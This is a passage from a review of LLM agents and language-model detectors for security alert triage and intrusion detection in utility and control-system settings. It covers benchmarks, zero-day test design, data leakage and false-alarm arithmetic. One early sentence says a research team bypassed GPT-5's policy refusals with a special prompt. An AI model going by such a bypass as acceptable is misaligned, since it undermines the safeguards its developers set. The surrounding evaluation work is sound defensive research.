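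GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4.1, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini is older and weaker than GPT-4.1, yet it caught 86% of the attacks in the first dataset. It also labelled 18 of the 50 false alarms as attacks, so part of that score comes from a tendency to flag alerts whether or not they are attacks. Nobody has yet measured how much the search matters by running the same model on the same alerts with and without it.

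The other half of SIABench covers investigations with many steps, using 25 incidents and 229 questions, such as which address the attacker used and which file the victim opened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly but got every answer right in only eight of the incidents. Errors carried over, because a model that failed to extract a malicious file could not answer later questions about it. GPT-5 also refused some material on policy grounds until the team bypassed its safeguards with a special prompt. A utility should check for such refusals before an emergency, since attack evidence can resemble a request for help with an attack.

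Jajodia and colleagues' separate set of exercises included one called "Compromised ICS Device", which was rated hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered four of its ten questions. This is very little evidence about control systems, and it is dated because they did not run the newer models on this exercise.

### How accurate human analysts are

A miss rate of 3% or 40% is hard to judge without knowing how well human analysts perform, and good figures for that are scarce. Begimher and colleagues, who work for Amazon Web Services, estimate that tier 2 analysts detect about 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute the figures to "SOC operational data" but do not explain how they obtained them. Such figures are hard to collect from daily work because attacks that everybody missed do not appear in the records.

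The SIR-Bench team's own agent caught 97.1% of the attacks in the benchmark and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. The team built the 794 cases by replaying 129 patterns from past cloud incidents, with variations that an LLM wrote and engineers reviewed. No analyst worked through the same cases, so the comparison with human analysts is rough. The 73.4% rejection rate may also be too high, because the results for the four types of incident give a combined rate of about 69%, just below the human range.

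The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files running on a server, rejecting only 48% of the false alarms. The logs it could read record changes to the cloud account but not what a program does inside a server, so better logs would help more here than a better model. The agent tended to escalate when it lacked evidence, whereas GPT-4.1 in ALERT-BENCH tended to dismiss, which is the riskier error.

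Begimher and colleagues also measured the share of facts requiring real investigation that the agent found. They report 41.9% overall, but this cannot be the average of their four categories, because the best category also scored 41.9% and the other three scored lower. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is about 34%. The agent often reached the right verdict without uncovering most of what had happened. That may be enough for triage, but a team that has to remove an intruder also needs the missing facts.

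### Attacks that raise no alert

Triage starts only after a detector raises an alert, so even a perfect triage agent will miss an attack that no detector has flagged, unless it comes across the attack while investigating something else. Wu and colleagues tested how well agents perform without alerts. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and scored agents on 589 questions, giving credit for partial progress. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 0.606 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.338.

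To imitate a new attack that evades detection, the researchers removed the alert tables and left only the raw logs. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when it searched the period of a single attack, and from 0.248 to 0.184 when it searched all 44 days. Part of the fall occurred because the researchers had written the questions from the alerts. Still, the agents rely on alerts from earlier detectors to find where to look. An operator who worries about novel attacks should not cut spending on detectors to pay for a triage agent.

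### Results from working centres

The university agent described above provides some of the best field evidence. Two researchers from Banstola and colleagues' team worked as tier 1 analysts during a 14-month study and built the agent around the procedures they had learned. Experienced fellow analysts then used it on live tickets for four months. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket.

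The time saving depends on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. More importantly, reuse does not show that the output was right, because a ticket would also count as a success if the analyst accepted a convincing but wrong dismissal from the agent. The results therefore show that analysts found the agent useful, but not that it misses few attacks. To measure misses, a centre would have to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts, or mix alerts from staged attacks with real ones.

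The analysts were persuaded because they could check the work quickly. The agent laid out its evidence as they would have done by hand, and later versions included a screenshot of each lookup. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience during six months in a multinational company's SOC, described in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. They and the staff built tools for tracing the causes of incidents, identifying devices and writing search queries. The staff were sceptical at first but kept using the tools. This too is evidence about adoption rather than accuracy.

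Analysts elsewhere mostly want the same kind of help. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used LLMs. Most preferred an assistant to automatic triage, although the security chief of one large company said it already used an LLM to triage alerts about logins from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the greatest risk. One manager said that when the tool works well, people skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody has formally assigned to it.

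The same manager's model had repeatedly flagged the company's nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule. About half of the practitioners blamed such errors on missing context rather than on the model. They specialise in security rather than LLMs, so they may be wrong about the cause, but the ALERT-BENCH transcripts also suggest that much depends on what the agent manages to look up.

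Field results from centres that monitor control systems are hard to find, and local context matters even more in these centres. In the earlier example of a controller whose settings change at 02:10, the SIEM might show only a valid login from an engineering workstation, which is consistent with either a repair or an intrusion. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving AIDA further tools to search maintenance and change records, but have not tested this.

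If the plant records every job in advance, a search that finds no work order is a good reason to escalate the alert. It is a much weaker reason if engineers often make urgent repairs first and fill in the form the next morning. Whoever sets up the agent has to find out which practice the plant follows and include it in the instructions, because the model cannot infer it from the logs.

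## Testing on attacks the detector has never seen

Researchers use "zero-day test" for several procedures, and a detector can do well on one and fail another. The table lists five, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What is new to the detector | What a good score shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the individual test records | It recognises attacks like those it trained on | Everything about new kinds of attack |
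| One attack type held out | Every example of that type | It can generalise to that type from the others, on the same network | Attacks that differ more, and other networks |
| Split by date | Everything recorded after a cut-off date | It copes with later attacks and later ordinary traffic | Whether the later attacks were new in kind |
| A different network | The equipment, the users and often the attacks | Its knowledge does not depend on one network | The cause of any failure, since so much differs at once |
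| An attack unknown to the testers | An attack that an independent team devises in secret | It can detect something nobody prepared it for | A precise detection rate, because such attacks are few |

A random split shuffles all the records and sets some aside for testing, so an attack that sends thousands of similar packets ends up in both the training and test sets. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed 384,746 exact duplicates from about 2.1 million records in CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset of staged attacks on an ordinary computer network. Without that step, the same record could appear in both sets.

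A model can also learn to recognise the laboratory setup instead of the attack. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) gives an example from UNSW-NB15, another dataset of this kind, in which different machines generated the attacks and the harmless traffic. Every packet carries a "time to live" counter that hints at which machine sent it, so a model can score almost perfectly by reading the counter, without learning anything about attacks.

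Holding out an attack type removes the first of these problems but not the second. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) showed how much this can change a detector's results on a control system. They used 274,628 packets from a gas pipeline testbed with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve, and three published detectors, none of which was a language model. For each of seven attack categories, they retrained the detectors without any example of that category and then tested them on it.

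One of the detectors, a random forest, found 97.8% of malicious parameter commands when it had been trained on such commands, and 2.2% when it had not. Yet it found practically all the attacks that misused function codes, even without training on them, because a strange function code stands out, whereas a malicious parameter command can look like one from an operator. Similarly, the detectors caught unfamiliar attacks that reported absurd pressure readings, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, but did much worse on one that kept its false readings mostly within the normal range. An average over held-out attacks therefore depends heavily on how many of them are obvious.

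Tests split by date are rarer. Atif and Ali summarise a 2024 comparison by Bui, Boffa and colleagues, in which the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT fell from 98% to 79% when the test attacks came from a later period. Mistral-7B, a much larger model, did no better than BERT in that study.

### What a general LLM may already have read

Holding out an attack type works when researchers control all the model's training data. Users of a general LLM lack this control, because its developer has already trained it on much of the public internet. Many public reports describe the malware behind the 2016 Kyiv blackout, so if a current LLM recognised that malware in a log, it would not have detected a new attack, even if the prompt contained no example of it.

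This contamination can take two forms. A model trained on a description of an attack has useful knowledge that it would also have in service, but the attack no longer tests how it responds to something new. If the training data included the test data with the answers, the model may instead recall those answers, which would not help it at a real plant. Both Modbus datasets on which Kong and colleagues tested GPT-4o were public before OpenAI released the model, so either form could have affected their results.

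Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on LLMs and security from leading conferences. They found that 47 had or probably had data leakage, where the training data includes test data or other information the model would not have in real use. Only ten of those papers discussed it. When the researchers added a fifth of the test data to the training data of a model that finds flaws in code, its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11. Most of the papers they reviewed concern flaws in code or the security of LLMs rather than intrusion detection, but intrusion detection researchers also rely on a few public datasets.

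Leakage is hard to prove from outside. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of texts from a public dataset of software flaws and asked for the rest. No model completed a single text, which the researchers consider strong evidence against leakage in that case. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. To avoid leakage, the researchers prefer to test only on data from after the model's training cut-off. That data must also stay private, or later models may train on it.

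### A GPT-2-type network in a simulated substation

*Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning*, by Manzoor, Khattar and colleagues, describes a more direct attempt to detect unseen attacks. They trained a network with GPT-2's structure on normal substation traffic and five types of attack, three on GOOSE messages and two on sampled values. They held out four other GOOSE attacks: a flood of messages, a fake fault, a fake normal state, and old messages replayed at random.

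The system works in four steps:

1. Before training, software averages records from the five known attack types in many combinations. This produces up to 700 artificial classes of attack, so that the models learn from more varied examples.
2. Several small neural networks learn to sort packets into these classes. The researchers call them weak classifiers because their answers are often wrong for unfamiliar attacks.
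3. When a packet arrives, each weak classifier gives a probability for every class.
4. The GPT-2-type network receives the newest packet and the ten before it, eleven in all, together with the weak classifiers' probabilities for each. It then decides whether the newest packet is an attack.

The in-context learning happens in step 4. When the first packet of an attack arrives, the ten earlier packets are all normal, so the network has to judge the new one from what it learned in training. If the intruder keeps sending, attack packets gradually replace the normal ones. The network can then compare the newest packet with others like it, although nobody has confirmed that any of them is an attack. The network's weights don't change.

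The table gives the share of attack packets that each method detected.

| Held-out attack | Ordinary decision tree | Vote of the weak classifiers | New network, first attack packet | New network, after more attack packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of messages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake fault | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake normal state | 0% | 60.8% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Random replay | 100% | 51.7% | 87.1% | 95.6% |

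The paper's headline figure, more than 85% on unseen attacks, is the lowest result for a first packet. The network clearly improves on its weak classifiers, but its whole advantage over an ordinary decision tree comes from the fake normal state, which the tree missed every time. The tree caught every random replay, while the network missed about 13% of them on the first packet. Random replay was also not very new, since the training attacks included another form of replay. On these figures, a substation would do better to run both the tree and the network than either one alone.

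For safety, the first packet matters most, because a single false message may be enough to open a breaker or keep a relay from acting during a real fault. With only the first packet, the network missed about 14% of the fake normal messages. By the time more packets have raised its accuracy to 95%, the equipment may already have responded. Later detections would still help operators recognize that an attack is under way, but they would not prevent its first effect.

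Manzoor and colleagues propose that a network controller should block the messages the detector flags. Their fastest set-up took an average of 2.44 milliseconds per packet on a graphics card, within the three-millisecond limit for trip messages, but detection took 99 milliseconds on an ordinary processor without special software. To keep up, the detector would examine only one in twelve sampled value messages. They also assume that preparing the data takes almost no time and that the controller acts instantly. Even if these assumptions held, a false alarm could block a genuine trip, as with the relay model of Saber and colleagues.

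The data come from a simulator, although the researchers call them "real-world". *ERENO: An Extensible Tool For Generating Realistic IEC-61850 Intrusion Detection Datasets* describes simulating the substation traffic of an existing Brazilian transmission line to generate more than 4.4 gigabytes of data. Moore explains that *ERENO* combines a model of the power system with a simulation of the network, and includes genuine short circuits so that a detector has to tell faults from attacks. Including them is a strength. Moore also reports that a simple decision tree scores highly on the data, and takes this as a sign that they are representative. The high scores could equally mean that the simulated attacks leave obvious traces, and the tree's perfect scores on three of the four held-out attacks support this second explanation.

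The training and test data come from the same simulated line, so the experiment also doesn't show how well the detector would work at other substations. *SASMaker* (2026) presents a newer open-source simulator that lets users define their own substation layouts. Researchers could use it to train a detector on one layout and test it on another, although both would still be simulated.

The network shares the GPT-2 structure, but its training took about an hour and used only packet data. Like DistilBERT, it is purely a classifier, which takes numbers from packets and chooses between "normal" and "attack". So this experiment is not evidence that a chatbot can find new attacks in logs.

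### One tie and two opposite results

In September 2026, Atif and Ali tested RoBERTa, a compact language model closely related to BERT, in three ways. They fine-tuned it and compared it with XGBoost, the method based on decision trees. Both worked on flows, records that summarise a connection by figures such as its duration and the number of bytes in each direction. RoBERTa received each flow as text, with each field's name followed by its value.

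The flows came from two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and the Canadian CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (CIC for short). Neither was recorded on a network with control equipment. The researchers used equal numbers of attack flows and harmless flows.

| Test | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on UNSW, F1 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Trained and tested on CIC, F1 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Trained on UNSW, tested on CIC, recall | 87.1% | 87.1% |
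| Trained on UNSW, tested on CIC, false positive rate | 27.5% | 77.6% |
| Trained on CIC, tested on UNSW, recall | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| UNSW with altered attack traffic, F1 at medium strength | 0.772 | 0.945 |

The two models tied when trained and tested on the same dataset. When trained on UNSW and tested on CIC, both found 87% of the attacks, but RoBERTa also flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 harmless flows. Its F1 on CIC was 0.658, slightly below the 0.667 that a program would score on this balanced test by labelling every flow an attack. When trained on CIC and tested on UNSW, both models missed nearly all the attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that the CIC attacks are mostly floods and repeated password guesses, so a model trained on them may learn to look for high volume and overlook the lower-volume UNSW attacks, but they did not test this explanation.

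The size of XGBoost's lead over RoBERTa on CIC is also unreliable, because the researchers used this supposedly unseen network to choose the fields, and judged them by XGBoost's results alone. To remove misleading fields such as the "time to live" counter, they tried three sets of fields and kept the one with which XGBoost did best on CIC. With the other two sets, XGBoost's F1 on CIC was only 0.05 and 0.03, although its score on UNSW hardly changed. A false positive rate of 27.5% would also rule out either model in practice.

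For the last test, Atif and Ali changed the recorded statistics of UNSW attack flows to look more like ordinary traffic. RoBERTa's performance fell much less than XGBoost's, and neither model raised more false alarms, because the harmless traffic stayed the same. This result favours RoBERTa, but the researchers trained it only once for each network, tried only one kind of alteration, and did not check whether a real attack could produce the altered statistics. RoBERTa also processed flows about 5,800 times more slowly than XGBoost.

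### Small changes to known attacks are a poor substitute for new ones

Altered attacks are easy to generate, and Zaro had planned to use them as a synthetic zero-day test. That test would work only if a detector that withstands altered attacks also recognised new ones. Zaro included held-out attack families only as a check, which failed so badly that it became the subject of the November 2026 study.

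Zaro set every detector to flag 1% of harmless flows, so that the results would be comparable, and repeated the training five times. The table gives average detection rates on CIC-IDS2017. The middle column shows each detector's worst result across several kinds of small changes.

| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks with small changes | Attack families absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
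| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

None of these is a language model, though FT-Transformer, a small network for tables of numbers, uses the same basic mechanism as LLMs. The lesson still applies to RoBERTa. Its success with altered traffic shows that it remains stable when attacks it was trained on are altered, but is little evidence that it can detect new kinds of attack.

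A slightly changed attack still resembles the examples in the training data, whereas one from a new family may look quite different. All four detectors caught every unseen distributed flood, probably because they had trained on floods from single sources. But XGBoost found only 4% of the flows from password guessing, a decades-old attack that was missing from its training data.

Chance also had a large effect on the results. The random forest found more than 80% of unseen port scans (probes that look for open services) in two of the five training runs and about 25% in the other three, although the runs differed only in the random choices made in sampling and training. A vendor who honestly reported one good run could therefore give a very misleading figure.

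The gap between altered and new attacks remained when Zaro split the data by date for three of the detectors. The false positive rate rose from the intended 1% to 1.4–1.6% because the later harmless traffic had changed. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest and XGBoost did better, finding 83% and 71% of the unseen families, but the convolutional network found only 28.5%.

Detectors that learn only from harmless traffic found few of the attacks, though in principle they should be suited to new ones. At the same 1% setting, an autoencoder found 4.6% of the attacks on average, and Isolation Forest found 10.5%. Ordinary networks produce many odd but harmless flows, and an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to trigger an alarm. Control traffic is more regular, so an autoencoder may do much better there, but a plant would need to measure this on its own network.

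### Prompting a general model without training

A prompted LLM needs no labelled attacks, so unfamiliar types might pose no special problem for it. *From Flows to Words* tested this approach on UNSW-NB15 with open models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Software turned each network flow into a short text and added warning flags for signs such as a very uneven exchange of data or an unusual service. The model returned a label and a probability of attack.

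With the flags and further instructions, a model with 7 billion parameters caught 87 of the 102 attacks among 200 flows, but also wrongly labelled 28 of the 98 harmless flows as attacks. A smaller model with a few examples in its prompt classified about 70% of 1,000 flows correctly. On 2,000 flows, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

The researchers then used 300 flows to choose a better alarm threshold and tested it on the other 1,700. The model caught all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless flows. XGBoost, trained on labelled flows in the usual way, was about 95% accurate on the dataset's standard test.

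*From Flows to Words* attributes the decline to the growing size of the test, but the model judged each flow separately, so the number of flows cannot have made it worse. The fall from 79% to 50% is too large to be due to chance, which suggests that the samples or settings differed in some other way. The result on 200 flows is therefore a weak basis for any claim.

These models are tiny by current standards, and a leading model might do far better. A higher score would still not show that it can detect zero-day attacks, because UNSW-NB15 has been public for about a decade and people who had studied the data chose the flags and their limits. "Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contained no examples.

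### A test an operator could demand

No published experiment described here combines held-out attacks, a different network, a general LLM and real control equipment, so an operator that wants such evidence has to ask for it. The protocol below is based on the failures above, and the vendor should agree to it before seeing any test data.

1. **Freeze the system.** The vendor records the exact model version, prompt, input fields and alarm threshold, and changes none of them afterwards. The version matters more than one might expect. When Evertz and colleagues ran two versions of GPT-4 on the same task, detecting hate speech, recall was 82% with one and 41% with the other.

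2. **Set the threshold on the plant's own traffic.** The vendor uses harmless recordings from earlier months to fix a false positive rate that the staff can handle. The operator then measures the actual rate on later months. These should include storms, equipment faults, maintenance and a change of shift.

3. **Hold out whole families of attack.** For a system that learns from labelled attacks, the vendor retrains it without each family in turn, at least five times, and reports every run. At least one family should consist of valid commands that nobody authorised, and another of false readings within the normal range. The operator looks at the worst family as well as the average. For a prompted LLM, retraining is impossible, so the vendor removes all examples and hints about the family from the prompt and repeats the test with several wordings.

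4. **Move to a second site.** The vendor may learn the new site's normal traffic but may not use its attacks to adjust anything. If no second site is available, a testbed with different equipment is the next best choice.

5. **Run a sealed exercise.** An independent team devises attacks after the model's training cut-off and stages them on a testbed, never on the running plant. Neither the vendor nor the staff who assess the alerts know the methods or the times. The team keeps the recordings private so that they remain useful for the next model.

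6. **Give simple detectors the same test.** These should include written protocol rules, a decision tree and an autoencoder. If the tree does as well as the language model, the operator can save the money.

For each attack, the report should give the times of the first alarm and the first physical effect. If an attack opens a breaker before the first alarm, the detection counts as late, no matter how many later packets the system flags.

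The operator should also decide in advance how many sealed attacks to use. If a detector catches ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to just under 10%, provided that no attack is a variation on another.

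## Working out how many alarms will be false

A detector can pass such a test and still be useless in service, where nearly everything it examines is harmless. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on its recall r, its false positive rate f and the base rate p. Out of N items, Np belong to attacks, and the detector flags rNp of them. The other N(1 − p) are harmless, and it wrongly flags fN(1 − p). Dividing real alarms by all alarms removes N:

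precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

With a recall of 90% and f and p both at 1%, this gives the 48% precision in the first section's table. On a network where one item in 100,000 belongs to an attack, the same detector's precision falls to 0.09%, or about 1,100 false alarms for every real one.

The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem. Axelsson (1999) brought the argument into intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. He counted every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that caught both intrusions would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones.

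Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more logs, while intrusions would not increase at the same rate. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the base rate among the main causes of alert fatigue.

The formula implies that half of the alarms will be real only if the false positive rate is about as low as recall times the base rate.

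### A million log events a day

Suppose a site records a million log events a day, ten of them belong to an attack, and the detector's recall is 0.9. The false positive rates are the averages Sun and colleagues measured for nine LLMs: 0.008% on the easier DARPA logs and 0.128% on the noisier ones.

| | Easier logs | Noisier logs |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms (10 × 0.9) | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms (999,990 × the false positive rate) | 80 | 1,280 |
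| Precision | 10% | 0.7% |
| Staff time at an assumed ten minutes per alarm | 15 hours | 215 hours |

A recall of 0.9 is generous. Judging by the published scores, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the better models, found slightly more than half of the attack events in two of the six DARPA logs and under a tenth in two others. It found nearly all of them in the remaining two, which contain only three or four attack events each. With a recall of 0.5, precision would be about 6% and 0.4%, and the staff would have just as many false alarms to read.

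The cost is hard to predict. If the published cost per file refers to a whole log, analysing a million events with Opus would cost between about $1 and $94, depending on the log. The slowest models answer in about a minute, but the benchmark's software starts only once it has the whole period of activity, so most of the delay would come from waiting for that period to end.

### Ten Modbus messages a second

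Suppose a control network carries ten messages a second, or 864,000 a day, nearly all of them harmless. In Kong and colleagues' test on the LeMay dataset, all of GPT-4o's errors were false alarms. They made up 1.78% of all messages, but only about 46% of the messages were harmless, so the false positive rate was 0.0178 ÷ 0.46, or about 3.9%.

At that rate, GPT-4o would raise about 33,000 false alarms a day, or one every 2.6 seconds. If the day also included 100 attack messages and GPT-4o caught them all, about 0.3% of its alarms would be real. LightGBM, the best of the trained detectors on that dataset, had a false positive rate of roughly 0.15%, which would still produce about 1,300 false alarms a day.

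Kong and colleagues put the cost at $0.42 to $1.42 per thousand messages, or about $360 to $1,230 a day. The upper figure includes 400 tokens of instructions with each message. The prompt they print looks longer than that, so the real cost may be higher unless the provider discounts repeated text.

The median answer took 0.91 seconds. At that speed, a model handling one message at a time would answer about 4,000 an hour. With 36,000 messages arriving each hour, the plant would need at least ten calls running in parallel.

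The plant could avoid most of this expense by storing the label for each combination of the six fields and calling the model only for new combinations. The false alarms would remain, but they probably come from a small number of combinations. An engineer could remove all the alarms from one of these by relabelling it as normal, but any attack message with the same combination would then pass too.

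### Ten thousand alerts a day

AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned triage agent, wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, a false positive rate of about 1.2%. If a centre received 10,000 alerts a day and five were real, AIDA would escalate about 117 harmless alerts at that rate and, at its measured recall of 96.9%, nearly all of the real ones. Precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real, would be about 4%.

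AIDA's precision was higher in the benchmark, at 95%, because 18% of the alerts there came from an attack, compared with 0.05% here. AIDA would still be useful here, since analysts would have 122 alerts to read instead of 10,000. On the second recording, it wrongly escalated two of 317 harmless alerts. That rate would mean about 63 false alarms a day, though two errors are too few to estimate it reliably.

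An investigation takes 12.7 seconds, so running 10,000 one after another would take 35 hours. The centre would need to run at least two at once, and more during a burst of alerts.

A base rate of five real alerts in 10,000 may be too high. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts that an American supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% of them, or one in 10,000, were associated with successful attacks. At that base rate, AIDA's precision would be 0.8%. At least another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, so precision also depends on whether the centre's staff want to be alerted to those.

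Real alerts also arrive in bursts. One break-in at the supercomputing centre in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts. The centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in more than four years, so on almost every day a triage agent there would have had none to find. Four of the 11 could not be detected from the network alerts. A control network should have far fewer alerts, but probably fewer attacks too.

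### Reducing the false alarms, and what it costs in recall

The table starts from the worse case in the first example and shows how two common remedies, a second signal and a higher threshold, would change it. The figures for both remedies are invented.

| Change | Real events flagged, of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,280 | 0.7% |
| A second, independent signal must agree | 7.2 | 13 | 36% |
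| A second signal must agree, but it shares half of the first one's false alarms | 7.2 | 640 | 1.1% |
| A higher alarm threshold | 4.4 | 4.4 | 50% |

The second signal has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two signals make errors independently, their recalls multiply, and so do their false positive rates. Recall falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and false alarms fall to a hundredth of their previous number. Most of that benefit disappears when the errors are related. Two LLMs that read the same log, for example, are likely to be misled by the same software update. Network traffic and physical measurements are a better pair, although maintenance can disturb both.

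Requiring both signals to agree also misses attacks that affect only one of them. An intruder who is still copying passwords has not yet changed any tank level, so the rule would not raise an alarm. Raising an alarm on either signal would increase recall to 98% but produce about 11,300 false alarms.

With a higher threshold, the detector raises an alarm only on stronger evidence. The table assumes that the scores of harmless and malicious events form two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, raising the threshold until half of the alarms are real cuts recall from 90% to 44%. Real scores will not follow this pattern exactly, but raising the threshold reduces both recall and false alarms for any detector. An LLM that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust.

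In a cascade, a simple detector runs first, and a second detector reads only what the first one flags. The arithmetic is the same as for two signals, but the more expensive model processes far fewer messages. Suppose a simple detector on the Modbus network catches 95% of attack messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. GPT-4o would then read about 8,640 messages a day, at a cost of $4 to $12. If the two detectors' errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 33,000 to about 330 a day.

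With a first stage, recall could be at most 95%, and it may be far lower for a new kind of attack. For example, if the first stage were Kus and colleagues' random forest, the LLM would never receive about 98% of the malicious parameter commands that were new to that detector. Written protocol rules or a baseline of normal behaviour would be a safer first stage.

Kong and colleagues also suggest using conventional detectors to screen out obviously harmless traffic. On the LeMay dataset, however, LightGBM caught every attack, so GPT-4o could have explained LightGBM's alarms but not found more attacks.

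**Grouping alarms into incidents.** Grouping helps less than one might expect if the false alarms are scattered. The chance that a group of n harmless events contains at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the million log events come from 100 computers and the software groups them by computer and hour, giving 2,400 groups of about 417 events each. At the higher false positive rate, 41% of the groups would contain at least one false alarm, so the staff would have about 990 groups to check instead of 1,280 alarms. On the Modbus network, with 20 controllers, practically every group would contain a false alarm, so an alarm would not help the staff decide which groups to check.

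Grouping works much better when one cause sets off many alarms, such as a faulty backup job that fails every minute. It can also improve recall for whole intrusions, because one flagged event is enough to draw attention to the rest. But a real alarm can end up in a group with forty harmless ones, and the analyst may close the group after reading only the first few.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five simple ways to rank alerts by how suspicious they are. They used eight datasets, seven from testbeds and one from a company network with a simulated attack. The most useful method was to count how many different rules raised an alert for the same machine within about an hour. Ranking by rarity alone was no better than chance on average.

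A weighted combination of all five ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the severity level that comes with each rule. The dataset with the fewest real alerts had 44 of them and 9,142 false ones. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of the real alerts, while ranking by severity alone would have put about 29 there. An analyst reading that top tenth would still have had to read about 919 alerts, 95% of them false.

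This method needs no LLM and very little computing power. It ranks each alert using the alerts before and after it, so with a one-hour window the ranking is ready half an hour after the alert. Using only earlier alerts removes the delay but lowers the average from 92% to 75%. A half-hour delay may be acceptable when an intruder is exploring the office network, but it is far too long when the intruder is already sending commands to breakers.

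Uetz and colleagues propose the ranking as a baseline for LLM triage. The dataset with 44 real alerts belongs to the same family of recordings as Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, so a direct comparison should be possible. A centre considering a triage agent at 11 cents an alert should try the ranking first.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so in the journal version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he used research on control rooms in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. This is his interpretation of older studies rather than a measured limit, but in all three examples above, well over half of the alarms are false.

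There has since been at least one controlled experiment on security alarms. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, had 51 participants judge simulated alarms. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86%. The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision and took 40% longer, but recognised about the same share of the real attacks.

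The lower precision is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because the formula applies to people too. Someone who recognises 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 30% of false ones would have a precision of 73% in the first group and 30% in the second, even if they were equally tired in both. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms impair people's work. A short experiment also cannot reproduce months of night shifts.

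*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The paper describes how tedious checking leads to burnout and eventually to desensitisation.

An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues offer the explanation that analysts often reserve the term for alarms with no real event behind them, while most of their unwanted alarms come from real but legitimate activity. Yang and colleagues put 49% of their alerts in that category. These alarms take time to check even when analysts don't call them false positives.

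### Why a false alarm costs more than time

False alarms in large numbers cause missed attacks. Kong and colleagues express the common view that missed attacks may delay detection, whereas false positives mainly add to workload and fatigue, but that describes the effect of a single false alarm rather than of many.

False alarms can draw staff's attention away from real attacks. In the Target breach, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detection tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because false alarms make most security centres unwilling to let a tool act on its own.

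Staff also add exclusions to rules that raise too many false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to the public collection of Sigma rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Each exclusion may have been reasonable when added, but it also stops the rule from raising an alarm on any attack that matches it.

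About a quarter of the attack techniques had only one rule in the collection, and the maintainers were no quicker to withdraw exclusions from those rules than from others. These are changes to a shared collection, and a utility may manage its own exclusions better or worse. A plant that installs a noisy detector should at least give every exclusion an expiry date.

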